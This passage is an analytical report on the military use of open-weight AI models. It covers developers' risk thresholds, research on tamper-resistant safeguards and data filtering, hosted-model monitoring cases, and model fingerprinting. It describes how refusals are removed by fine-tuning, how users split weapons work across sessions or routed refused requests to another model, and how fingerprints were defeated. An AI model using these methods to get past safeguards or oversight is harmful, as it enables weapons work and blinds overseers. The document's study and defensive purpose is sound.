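| Source | Main risks with thresholds or close tracking |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind's framework | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
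| Anthropic's 2025 policy | CBRN weapons, autonomous AI research |
| Frontier Model Forum's account of the industry consensus | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous behavior |

These entries come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). None of these documents lists conventional weapons or targeting. That explains the gap in OpenAI's study, which tested two of the three risks tracked in the company's framework.

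The categories may change. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The incident gave OpenAI a reason to rewrite its rules on hacking and containment, but it did not give the company a reason to add a rule on drones.

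Developers have reasons to leave conventional weapons out of pre-release testing. Their policies focus on catastrophes, and a pathogen could kill far more people than a drone. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make a biological weapon, whereas armies lawfully buy guided weapons, and some of those armies are the developers' customers. Much of the engineering skill needed for guided weapons also has civilian uses. For example, a film crew can use software that keeps a camera pointed at a moving car. A developer that tried to keep its model below a low threshold for weapons capability might therefore have to make it worse at robotics in general.

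These are good arguments against a strict limit but weak ones against testing. A developer that tested how well a model could guide drones before releasing it could warn governments, delay publication or publish only a smaller model, even if its policy didn't require any of these. Large numbers of cheap drones can also cause great harm, so the comparison with a pathogen depends on how many people a model would help and how much.

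A useful threshold would have to specify a task, a user and a baseline. For instance, a developer might promise not to publish a model if three engineers with no drone experience could use it to write working guidance software in half the time they would need with the best public model. To test this, the developer would have to fine-tune both models, recruit engineers and give them several weeks to work. This would cost much more than an automated simulation, but far less than the millions of dollars in computing that OpenAI assumed its attacker could spend.

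## Making models harder to retrain for military use

A developer whose tests reveal a worrying ability in a model can publish the model, withhold it, or try to publish a version that stays bad at the task even after someone retrains it. Researchers call this property tamper resistance and have tried to achieve it in two ways. One is to train a finished model so that later fine-tuning doesn't restore a blocked ability. The other is to filter the subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

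The studies below cover biology, chemistry, hacking, medicine and general harmful requests. None of them involves blocking targeting, planning or drone software, so they are relevant to military use only by analogy.

### Training against simulated attacks

Safeguards that developers add at the end of training are easy to remove. One such safeguard is unlearning, or training a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which researchers reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Unlearning probably hides most of the knowledge without erasing it, so the model relearns quickly.

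Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prevent this by making the attack part of the training. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), has four steps:

1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
2. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the blocked subject for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. It measures how well the copy now handles the subject.
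4. It adjusts the original model's weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while also training the model to keep its ordinary abilities.

The developer repeats the last three steps hundreds of times with different attacks. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

*L(θ) = a × E[H(A(θ))] + b × R(θ)*

A(θ) is the model after a simulated attack A. H is a penalty that is low when the attacked model is still bad at the blocked subject, and E is the average over many attacks. R is a penalty that rises when the model gets worse at ordinary text before any attack. a and b set the balance between the two penalties. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set a to 4 and b to 1. Because H depends on the attacked model, a model whose knowledge is well hidden but returns within 64 steps of retraining gets a high penalty.

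The choice of H mattered a great deal. When the researchers used H to maximize the attacker's prediction errors, the errors were huge for the first few steps of an attack but then fell quickly, so the attacker only had to keep going. They had more success with an H that rewarded the attacked model for spreading its predictions over many possible words, which eventually hindered the simulated attack from beginning to end.

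They tested the method on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows average scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where guessing gets 25 percent. The last column shows how much TAR reduced the model's general knowledge before any attack.

| Subject | No safeguard | Best rival method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
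|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept most of the hazardous knowledge inaccessible, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. Few developers would accept that loss, since it could make a model worse than its competitors. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 63.9 percent of test requests, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary Llama model.

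### No defense held up in TamperBench

Developers usually choose the attacks they test their own defenses against. Some report that their safeguards survive thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers have found that the best ones last a few hundred steps. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test, to settle such differences. They ran it on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defenses.

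The test uses nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an ordinary business might, and six fine-tune it on harmful data. The ninth changes the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, because a defense may resist an attack at one setting and fail at another.

Hossain and colleagues scored the results on two tests. In the first, an automatic grader rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. The second measured general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on the second test. Without that limit, an attack could count as a success even if it ruined the model. When they maximized harmfulness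 alone, one Qwen model fell from 59 to 18 percent on the second test, which would make it little use to an attacker.

All 21 models failed, each scoring above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR did best among the five defended versions, with its highest harmfulness score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18 percent on the knowledge test, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

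Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defenses to three models. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models trained to follow instructions. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered the Llama models' scores on the knowledge test to between 7 and 9 percent, and the attacks still worked. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

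Some defenses worked against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful examples. After careful tuning, Booster cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defenses could help a company that fine-tunes a model on mixed data and wants to avoid accidentally damaging its safeguards. Someone trying to remove the safeguards could get around these defenses by using more harmful examples.

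Larger models were no safer. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on just 64 harmful examples and reached a score of 0.93.

The benchmark measures refusals, so it doesn't directly test TAR's stronger claim, which is about knowledge. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison because two other research groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. For a military user, refusals are the relevant part anyway. Engineers had already removed most of them from a version of EdgeRunner 20B with little loss of performance, and TamperBench suggests that OpenAI could not have prevented this with the defenses now available.

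### Leaving the subject out of training

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested the idea that retraining can't quickly teach a model material that was left out of its original training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had removed biology text that could help someone make a biological weapon, such as research on how viruses become more transmissible.

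Their filter works in two stages. First, a program looks for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and passes every document with fewer than two. This clears more than 90 percent of the documents with almost no computing. A small language model then reads the rest and flags which to remove. Running the filter took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8 percent of the total.

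The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid one of the safeguards they used for comparison.

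However, a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. Filtered models did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer before the question. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of a subject, stopped filtered models from using the passage this way. But every defense failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

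O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not a large amount. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-center chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. They expect the data to be a bigger obstacle than the computing. Their attack used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents from a project that had spent more than $200,000 producing it and similar collections and tests. An attacker without a ready-made collection would need money and expert help to find the right papers, judge their quality and prepare them.

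### Broad subjects come back faster

Filtering seems to be much weaker when the subject is broad. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medicine, which removed a fifth of the training text. A filtered model with about a billion parameters then needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of one novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

That is 3,000 times less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specialized facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing in general, which is easier to learn. Their model was also much smaller. Still, the breadth of medicine probably explains part of the gap. A medical filter leaves in articles on biology, food and sport, and a model can learn much of what it needs to catch up from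 those.

Glarou and Jaggi got better results by also taking one training step in the opposite direction on medical text after every 50 ordinary steps, which made the model worse at predicting that text. The model then needed 2.1 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its general performance hardly changed. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from three times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion. If that trend continued, the method could matter for large models, but Kimi K3 is about 2,700 times larger than the biggest model they tested. Also, 2.1 million tokens is only about as much text as 20 novels or a shelf of field manuals.

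Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, propose a finer filter that removes individual words and phrases but keeps the rest of each document. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest test, this filter roughly doubled the text needed to catch up, to 230,000 tokens.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar on a commercial model in October 2026. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software, although it had not intended to train this ability. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the data for a middle stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

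Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which makes their effect measurable. In its in-house test, a model is given the source code of a program, such as the Linux kernel, that has a recently discovered flaw, and must write a working attack.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

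The cuts doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they removed only about a sixth of the 57 points it would otherwise have gained over K3. Most of the improvement evidently came from better general coding and reasoning. A model that can follow a large program and find out why it crashes has many of the skills needed to attack that program.

This filtering was also milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Earlier and more thorough filtering might have had a larger effect.

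Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that Moonshot did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest goal than making the model harmless. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the score for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score by 4.8 points without the cuts to its hacking ability, but with them it scored 4.7 points lower. An attacker looking for the best public hacking model therefore gained little from the release, at least until someone fine-tunes K3.1 Pro on security tasks again.

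### Why military skills are hard to isolate

*Deep Ignorance* studied a subject that is easy to separate from the rest of what a model learns. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Most military skills are not precise knowledge confined to a small share of documents.

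| Military skill | What a filter would have to remove | Civilian work that would suffer | How a military could restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and staff work | Manuals, military history, war reporting | Teaching, journalism, humanitarian aid | Train on published manuals or its own |
| Planning operations | Material on logistics, scheduling and maps | Freight, disaster relief | Train on records of exercises |
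| Recognizing vehicles and people | Many photographs of streets and roads | Traffic surveys, search and rescue | Label its own drone footage |
| Flight software | Control engineering and much programming | Delivery, farming and survey drones | Use simulators and test flights |

Doctrine is the easiest knowledge to replace after filtering, although it looks like the best candidate for filtering because it is written down. If EdgeRunner's 1.6 million training records averaged 200 tokens, one pass through them would total 320 million tokens, slightly more than the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used, and the company made ten passes. Many users wouldn't need to retrain the model, because filtered models can use documents included in a prompt. A staff officer who wants a summary of a manual can give the model the manual.

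A filter for military doctrine would also catch a lot of harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues could start from words like "pathogen", which rarely appear outside biology and medicine, but military words such as "target", "mission" and "strike" also appear in sales reports, charity brochures and baseball coverage. A classifier could sort out most of these, but developers would still have to decide whether to remove histories of the Second World War and news stories about Ukraine. Removing them would make the model much less useful to historians and aid workers.

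Flight software poses a different problem because much of the skill is general. A drone that delivers medicine to a village does almost the same thing as the drones in Anthropic's payload test. Even if a developer deleted every document about armed drones from the training data, a model trained on robotics courses and open-source autopilots could still do most of the work. In the closest available comparison, K3.1 Pro still solved 81 percent of the hacking tasks after Moonshot removed the security material and kept the coding material.

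There is less evidence about image recognition, since the models in *Deep Ignorance* handled only text. In principle, a developer could remove pictures of tanks and missile launchers from a model's training data. But the model would still learn to find cars and trucks in aerial photographs, and an army has plenty of its own pictures to train it to tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

Tamper-resistance training has the same difficulty. The first term in its formula rewards a model for staying bad at the blocked task after an attack, and the second rewards it for staying good at everything else. If the blocked task is dropping a weight on a vehicle and everything else includes delivering a package to a moving boat, the two terms push the same model parameters in opposite directions. The developer then has to accept either a weak safeguard or a model that is bad at robotics. Results from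 easier subjects already suggest this trade-off. In most of Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the model that had lost its medical knowledge also did noticeably worse on biology questions, while its general knowledge declined much less.

An army is also a much stronger attacker than these studies assume. Tamirisa and colleagues consider only attackers who use far less computing power than the original training did, because anyone with more could train their own model without safeguards. A large state could approach or exceed that limit. It also has data that nobody else can buy, such as radar recordings and its staff's questions to earlier assistants. And it can work for a year on a project that a small company could not sustain.

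### Narrow subjects where filtering could help

Some weapons knowledge resembles the biology in *Deep Ignorance* in that it consists of exact facts, comes from few documents and has little civilian use. Plausible examples include the design of warhead fuzes, the signals of particular military radars, how missile seekers reject decoys, and recipes for explosives and chemical agents. Leaked technical manuals would be a good place to start, because a developer could remove them from the training data without making the model less useful for ordinary engineering.

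Filtering these subjects would do little against a state that builds such weapons, since it already has the documents. The defense researcher in China who used Claude to rank air-defense targets could have supplied radar data from military archives. An armed group is less likely to have such documents, so filtering would hinder it more.

Filtering also avoids a problem with refusals, which obstruct bomb-disposal specialists along with everyone else. If a developer filters out material on explosives, an army can fine-tune the model on its own restricted manuals, while a militia has nothing comparable to train on. A developer can also restore the material for customers it trusts, and Rathi and Radford suggest publishing a filtered model and keeping a full version for approved users. They found that a developer could add the missing material back without starting again, so the full version would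 be fairly inexpensive to train.

The barrier lasts only as long as the data stay scarce. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers improved some hazardous abilities of Evo 2, a DNA model, by fine-tuning it on certain viral genomes that its developers had left out of its training. An attacker can therefore get around a filter on published information with little more than a download and some computing time.

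### Raising the cost for small groups

Defenders of these methods reply that a safeguard can be useful without stopping everyone. An obstacle that the Chinese army could easily overcome might still defeat a small armed group. On this view, the right measure of a safeguard is how many potential users give up.

The argument is sound, but it supports removing narrow technical knowledge much more strongly than it supports defending refusals. Current defenses for refusals hardly make retraining harder. Fine-tuning on 64 examples was enough to break those of a 70-billion-parameter model, and any group that can fine-tune a model can write or find that many. Restoring technical knowledge takes thousands of good documents. A small group could afford $100 of computing but would have trouble assembling those documents on a subject it doesn't understand, and it might not notice if half the documents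 were wrong. Documents on doctrine and general programming are free, so that knowledge would still be easy to restore.

A model's size may protect it better than any of these methods. Holding Kimi K3's weights takes three large servers, and fine-tuning the model takes more memory than running it. Few armed groups have such equipment, though they could rent it or choose a smaller model.

Small groups can also benefit from other people's work. Bengio and colleagues report that many modified models already in circulation were made specifically to do harmful tasks or to work without safeguards. One skilled person can spend a month restoring a blocked ability and post the result, and anyone else can then download it. For most subjects, the barrier therefore works only if it stops the most capable person willing to share. Restricted weapons data may be an exception, because the states that hold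 it have good reasons not to publish a model trained on it.

Filtering is still worth doing for the narrow subjects because it took O'Brien and colleagues less than 1 percent of their computing, and they measured no loss in their models' unrelated skills. TAR's loss of more than 10 points in general knowledge is much harder to justify, especially since a determined user can remove the safeguard.

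## What can be monitored after release

A developer that can't stop people from retraining its model for military work might still hope to notice it. A company that hosts its model has a fair chance of noticing, because every request passes through its servers. Anthropic's September 2026 report is the most detailed public account of such monitoring, and it is a useful baseline for judging what a developer can still monitor once the weights are public.

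### Six weapons cases on a hosted model

Anthropic describes three conventional-weapons cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of the six, the users were building weapons or software for weapons: the Yemeni rocket cell, the Russian drone team, and two Chinese users working on air-defense targeting and an anti-torpedo system. In the fifth, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy foreign goods, probably for Russian defense customers. In the sixth, a user in China collected public information on a foreign microwave weapon and its suppliers and wrote briefings on it for senior officials.

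Anthropic chose these six as the most notable of the cases it had detected, so their number doesn't measure how often this happens. It also describes some military work separately. In one example, an Iran-linked user had Claude help use public ship-tracking data, satellite imagery and photo captions to compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces.

Anthropic says little about what first raised its suspicions in the weapons cases. It gives a fuller account of a biology case from May 2026, which shows how an investigation can proceed:

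1. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research.
2. Staff reviewed the request and noticed that a military institute was to do the work.
3. Investigators traced the account to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.
4. Anthropic banned the linked accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told other AI companies and government authorities.

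The third step matters a great deal in weapons work because a single request often looks harmless. The Moscow procurement manager asked for price quotes and tender documents, and said that some German-made sensors were for civilian biomedical work. But the same manager also had Claude write briefings that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic could connect these requests because it hosted both conversations.

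Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally uncovered weapons programs from recovered hardware and public sources, often after someone has used the weapon. A model's host can see the design work as it happens, then ban the user, train its filters on what it has learned, and warn others. After these cases, Anthropic introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

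Banned users often return. The operator of the virus-research platform was back within days of being banned. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. An armed group would have trouble organizing that many accounts, but it could buy access from a reseller that already has them.

### The Yemen cell

The Yemen case, which Anthropic calls GTG-87001, is a good test of monitoring because the users were determined and the company could see much of what they did. The cell was working on a guided rocket and two missile projects. It ran several copies of Claude, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

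Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions. Other users have had similar success with this tactic. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards did worse when the developer broke the work into smaller pieces.

The ban came after the cell had test-fired a rocket and gone back to Claude to ask why the test had failed. By then the cell had also built an offline simulation toolkit, so although it lost its AI programmers, it could still test designs without Claude or commercial engineering software. Anthropic doesn't say how good the toolkit is.

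Monitoring still partly succeeded in this case. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, and governments received a warning they might not otherwise have had. SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI, Anthropic Says* (2026), an Associated Press story, places the users in territory controlled by the Houthi rebels. Their location doesn't prove they worked for the Houthis, and Anthropic does not name an organization behind them.

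### Download registration and model-sharing sites

After a developer publishes weights, the download is the last event it can count on having a chance to observe. Some developers use gating, which requires people to register before downloading a model. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, applicants give the developer their username and email address. The developer can approve everyone automatically or decide case by case, and can download a list of all applicants, as Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains. For Llama, applicants fill in their details and accept the license, and Meta's download guide, *Hugging Face*, says a review can take a few days.

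Gating turns some people away. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a post on Hugging Face, a user from the Harbin Institute of Technology asks Meta to reverse its refusal to grant access to SAM 3, a model that picks out objects in images. The user described the work as non-commercial research on robots. The institute has close ties to China's defense industry. The post doesn't include Meta's reason, but a cautious reviewer might have refused because picking out objects is also the first step in finding targets, or simply because of the institute's name.

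The refusal probably made little difference to what the institute can do. An applicant can give a false name or ask a colleague abroad to download the files, and often doesn't need to, because other users post copies of gated models that require no registration. The developer's list therefore records people who were willing to identify themselves, but not what they did with the model. If a contractor named in a scandal is on the list, the developer can show that the contractor accepted the license, which would help in court.

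Hugging Face can monitor more than a model's developer can. It has records of which accounts download and upload models, and uploaders often state which base model they started from. If someone posted a Llama model fine-tuned for choosing targets, Hugging Face could remove it or ask for registration. But the site hosts more than 2 million models, so its staff can't examine each one, and an uploader can leave out the description. A bigger limitation is that armies have no reason to upload their models. EdgeRunner downloaded the publicly available gpt-oss and kept its own version private, as a Chinese or Russian military laboratory would.

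### Companies that host open models

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company because they don't want to run servers. That company sees prompts and answers, just as Anthropic does with Claude, and it can log them, filter them and ban users. The developer sees them only if it is also the host, so OpenAI doesn't see what a soldier asks gpt-oss through another company's service.

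Some military users appear to send requests through the developers' hosted services. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One came from a user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army. The user thought Kimi, Moonshot's model, was analyzing security-camera data to find out whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek relayed requests from someone handling data for a Russian agency associated with the Ministry of Defence, and these requests included working passwords for a government database.

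Anthropic competes with Moonshot and DeepSeek and has not published the underlying records. If its account is right, people doing sensitive state work typed it into commercial services, where the host could have read all of it. Moonshot and DeepSeek were in the best position to act because the users were their customers, but a Chinese company is unlikely to ban the Chinese army. Anthropic could close only the fraudulent accounts that carried the requests.

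A host that does want to act may still be unable to see what its users are doing. Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations. The virus-research platform used such a service to hide its content. Its developer also added a feature that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A weapons team could split its work in a similar way, using a hosted model for ordinary programming and its own copy of an open-weight model for anything suspicious, so that the host would see only the harmless part of the project.

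### Cloud providers

A user who doesn't own suitable chips can rent them. The cloud provider knows who pays, which machines they use, for how long, and how much data moves in and out. It can suspend the customer's account or comply with a court order. But it normally doesn't inspect what runs on a rented machine, and renting chips for a day to fine-tune a military model looks much like renting them to fine-tune a medical one.

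Military users can't be identified by how much computing they use, either. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. EdgeRunner's final run made ten passes through 1.6 million records. If the records averaged 200 tokens each, the run covered 3.2 billion tokens, which comes to about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations for a model with 20 billion weights. The Biden administration's short-lived control on closed models started at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than 250,000 times as many. A reporting rule with a threshold low enough to cover EdgeRunner's run would also cover a huge number of businesses and university laboratories.

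The Russian drone team rented a graphics computer to train models and commercial virtual servers to disguise its location from Anthropic. Anthropic found the team because the team used Claude, and does not report that any of the rental companies had noticed it. These companies could check their customers' identities more thoroughly, but a banned customer can go to a competitor in another country, and a state can use its own data centers.

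### Fingerprints that identify a model's origin

An investigator who obtains a military model can look for evidence of which model it was built from. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the new model keeps measurable traces of the original, which researchers call a fingerprint.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test whether two models are related by comparing the order of their internal units. Models that started training separately are unlikely to have their units in the same order, while a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. The researchers shuffle one model's units many times and check whether the original order matches the other model better than the shuffled ones do. This gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least that good if the models were unrelated. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 design,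 the tests identified all 69 related pairs. One of those models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measure how strongly each layer of a model changes the signal passing through it:

*ρ = size of the change made by the layer ÷ size of the signal entering it*

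The TrFP method records ρ for 200 test sentences, along with how ρ changes from layer to layer and how far the signal has moved from its starting point. It classifies two models as related if their records have a similarity score of at least 0.5. In the main test, it correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs.

Five older methods did worse at the same cut-off. PCS and ICS, which compare weights, never matched unrelated models but missed 6 to 8 percent of the related ones. Three methods that compare internal signals found every related pair but also matched between 71 and 100 percent of the unrelated pairs. The shared cut-off may be unfair to one of them, AttnDiff, whose scores averaged 0.99 for related pairs and 0.75 for unrelated ones. A stricter cut-off would probably improve its results.

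The table shows how similar five retrained models remained to Llama 2 7B, according to Tang and colleagues.

| Retrained model | Further training, in tokens | PCS | ICS | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Finance | 5 million | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chinese Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.53 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
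| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

A typical military model should be easy to trace. EdgeRunner was trained on an estimated 3.2 billion tokens, counting all ten passes, which is well below the amounts at which the weaker methods fail. However, the results depend on how researchers run the tests. *AttnDiff* (2026) applied ICS to the same models and gave Code Llama a score of 0.51, compared with 0.02 in the table. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the higher score would identify Code Llama as a relative of Llama 2.

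Fingerprinting could also lead to false accusations, even though it wrongly matched none of the 672 unrelated pairs. By a standard statistical rule, that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.45 percent, and possibly higher, because many of the pairs involve the same few model families. At 0.45 percent, comparing one model with all 2 million on Hugging Face could produce 9,000 false matches. Fingerprints are therefore better for checking a particular suspected model than for searching a whole site. Zhu and colleagues' p-values are more suitable for a search because they can be extremely small for related models.

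These tests don't detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of the one it learned from, because no weights passed between them. The "DeepSeek-70B" that a Chinese military laboratory asked for is a Llama model trained further on R1's answers, so the tests would match it to Llama but not to R1. The small models that Chinese military researchers distilled from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would not match either company's weights.

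An investigator who can only question a model has less reliable tools. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports high detection rates and almost no false matches in tests of five base models and about 700 suspect models. A developer can also insert a fingerprint before release by training the model to respond distinctively to certain questions. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), nearly all the inserted fingerprints survived light fine-tuning in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. But in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), fine-tuning on French conversations completely erased one older kind of fingerprint from all three models tested and another from two of them, while the design proposed in the paper survived.

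Few of these tests involved someone trying to hide a model's origin. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) played the part of a dishonest host in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* and defeated nine of ten question-based methods at least 94 percent of the time. Fingerprints that use the model's internals are harder to defeat. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues trained two models for 1,000 steps to try to disguise them, and their fingerprinting method still recognized both.

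So far, fingerprints have mostly helped expose copying among public models. In 2024, the developers of Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders showed that it was an uncredited copy of another model. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) presents evidence that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE may derive from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, though this is not settled. In both cases anyone could examine or query the suspect model, whereas outsiders have no such access to a military model on a closed network.

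### Papers, tenders and captured equipment

Most of what outsiders know about military use of open-weight models comes from what the users publish. The ChatBIT paper names Llama, Chinese military units have named DeepSeek in tenders, and EdgeRunner named gpt-oss in its report. Anyone can read such documents, so journalists and think tanks have found more cases this way than the developers have. The developer can then complain, change its license, or sue if the user is within reach of a court. A government can put the supplier on a sanctions list.

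Military users can easily stop disclosing which models they use. Researchers can write "an open-source language model" instead of naming their base model, and a buyer can move its tenders to a closed platform. The Chinese army's tenders that mention DeepSeek are already offline. Public information is therefore most useful for tracking users who want funding, customers or academic credit, and it gives a poor picture of secret programs.

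Captured equipment could help a government learn which models its opponent relies on. Investigators already identify the chips in drones that crash in Ukraine, and they could also examine a language model found on a drone. If they could copy the weights, they could probably identify the base model from its fingerprint, even after heavy fine-tuning. They could not determine who had downloaded the model, because every copy of a public release is identical.

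### A laptop with no network connection

EdgeRunner designed its model to run offline on soldiers' laptops, so the whole list can be applied to a real kind of product. Suppose a contractor downloads a model, fine-tunes it on rented chips, and installs it on a thousand army laptops.

| Source of information | Before delivery | Once the laptop is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Download registration | The contractor's name, if the model is gated; gpt-oss is not | Nothing |
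| Model-sharing site | A download, among a great many others | Nothing |
| Company hosting the open model | Requests, if the contractor first tried the model there | Nothing |
| Cloud provider | Which chips the contractor rented, and for how long | Nothing |
| Fingerprint | The base model, if the contractor lets someone test its version | The base model, if someone inspects or captures a laptop |
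| Papers, tenders and advertising | Whatever the contractor or army chooses to publish | The same |

Almost everything an outsider could notice about a military fine-tuning project happens before the model is delivered, when the work looks like any other commercial fine-tuning. Once the model is on an army laptop, nobody outside the army would know if an officer started using it to rank targets instead of summarizing manuals.

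The army can monitor the laptop by having the software save each conversation and collecting the records when the laptop returns to base. American forces already keep such records, since the Army's 1.4 million CamoGPT conversations later served as training data for EdgeRunner-Camo. An inspector general or a legislature could ask to see these records, but the developer of the base model couldn't unless a contract gave it the right.

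A developer could try to monitor the model's users, for example by supplying it only with software that must periodically connect to a server. But anyone can run the weights with other software. Armies would also rightly reject a model that sent messages from a secret network.

### The cost to privacy and lawful users

Monitoring thorough enough to find weapons work also exposes a lot of other people's work. The requests that Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese company, Xiaomi, passed to Claude included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users, many of them customers of services popular in the United States and Europe. Those users presumably never agreed to let Anthropic see this data. Zero data retention protects hospitals and law firms from such exposure, but it also kept the virus-research platform from being scrutinized.

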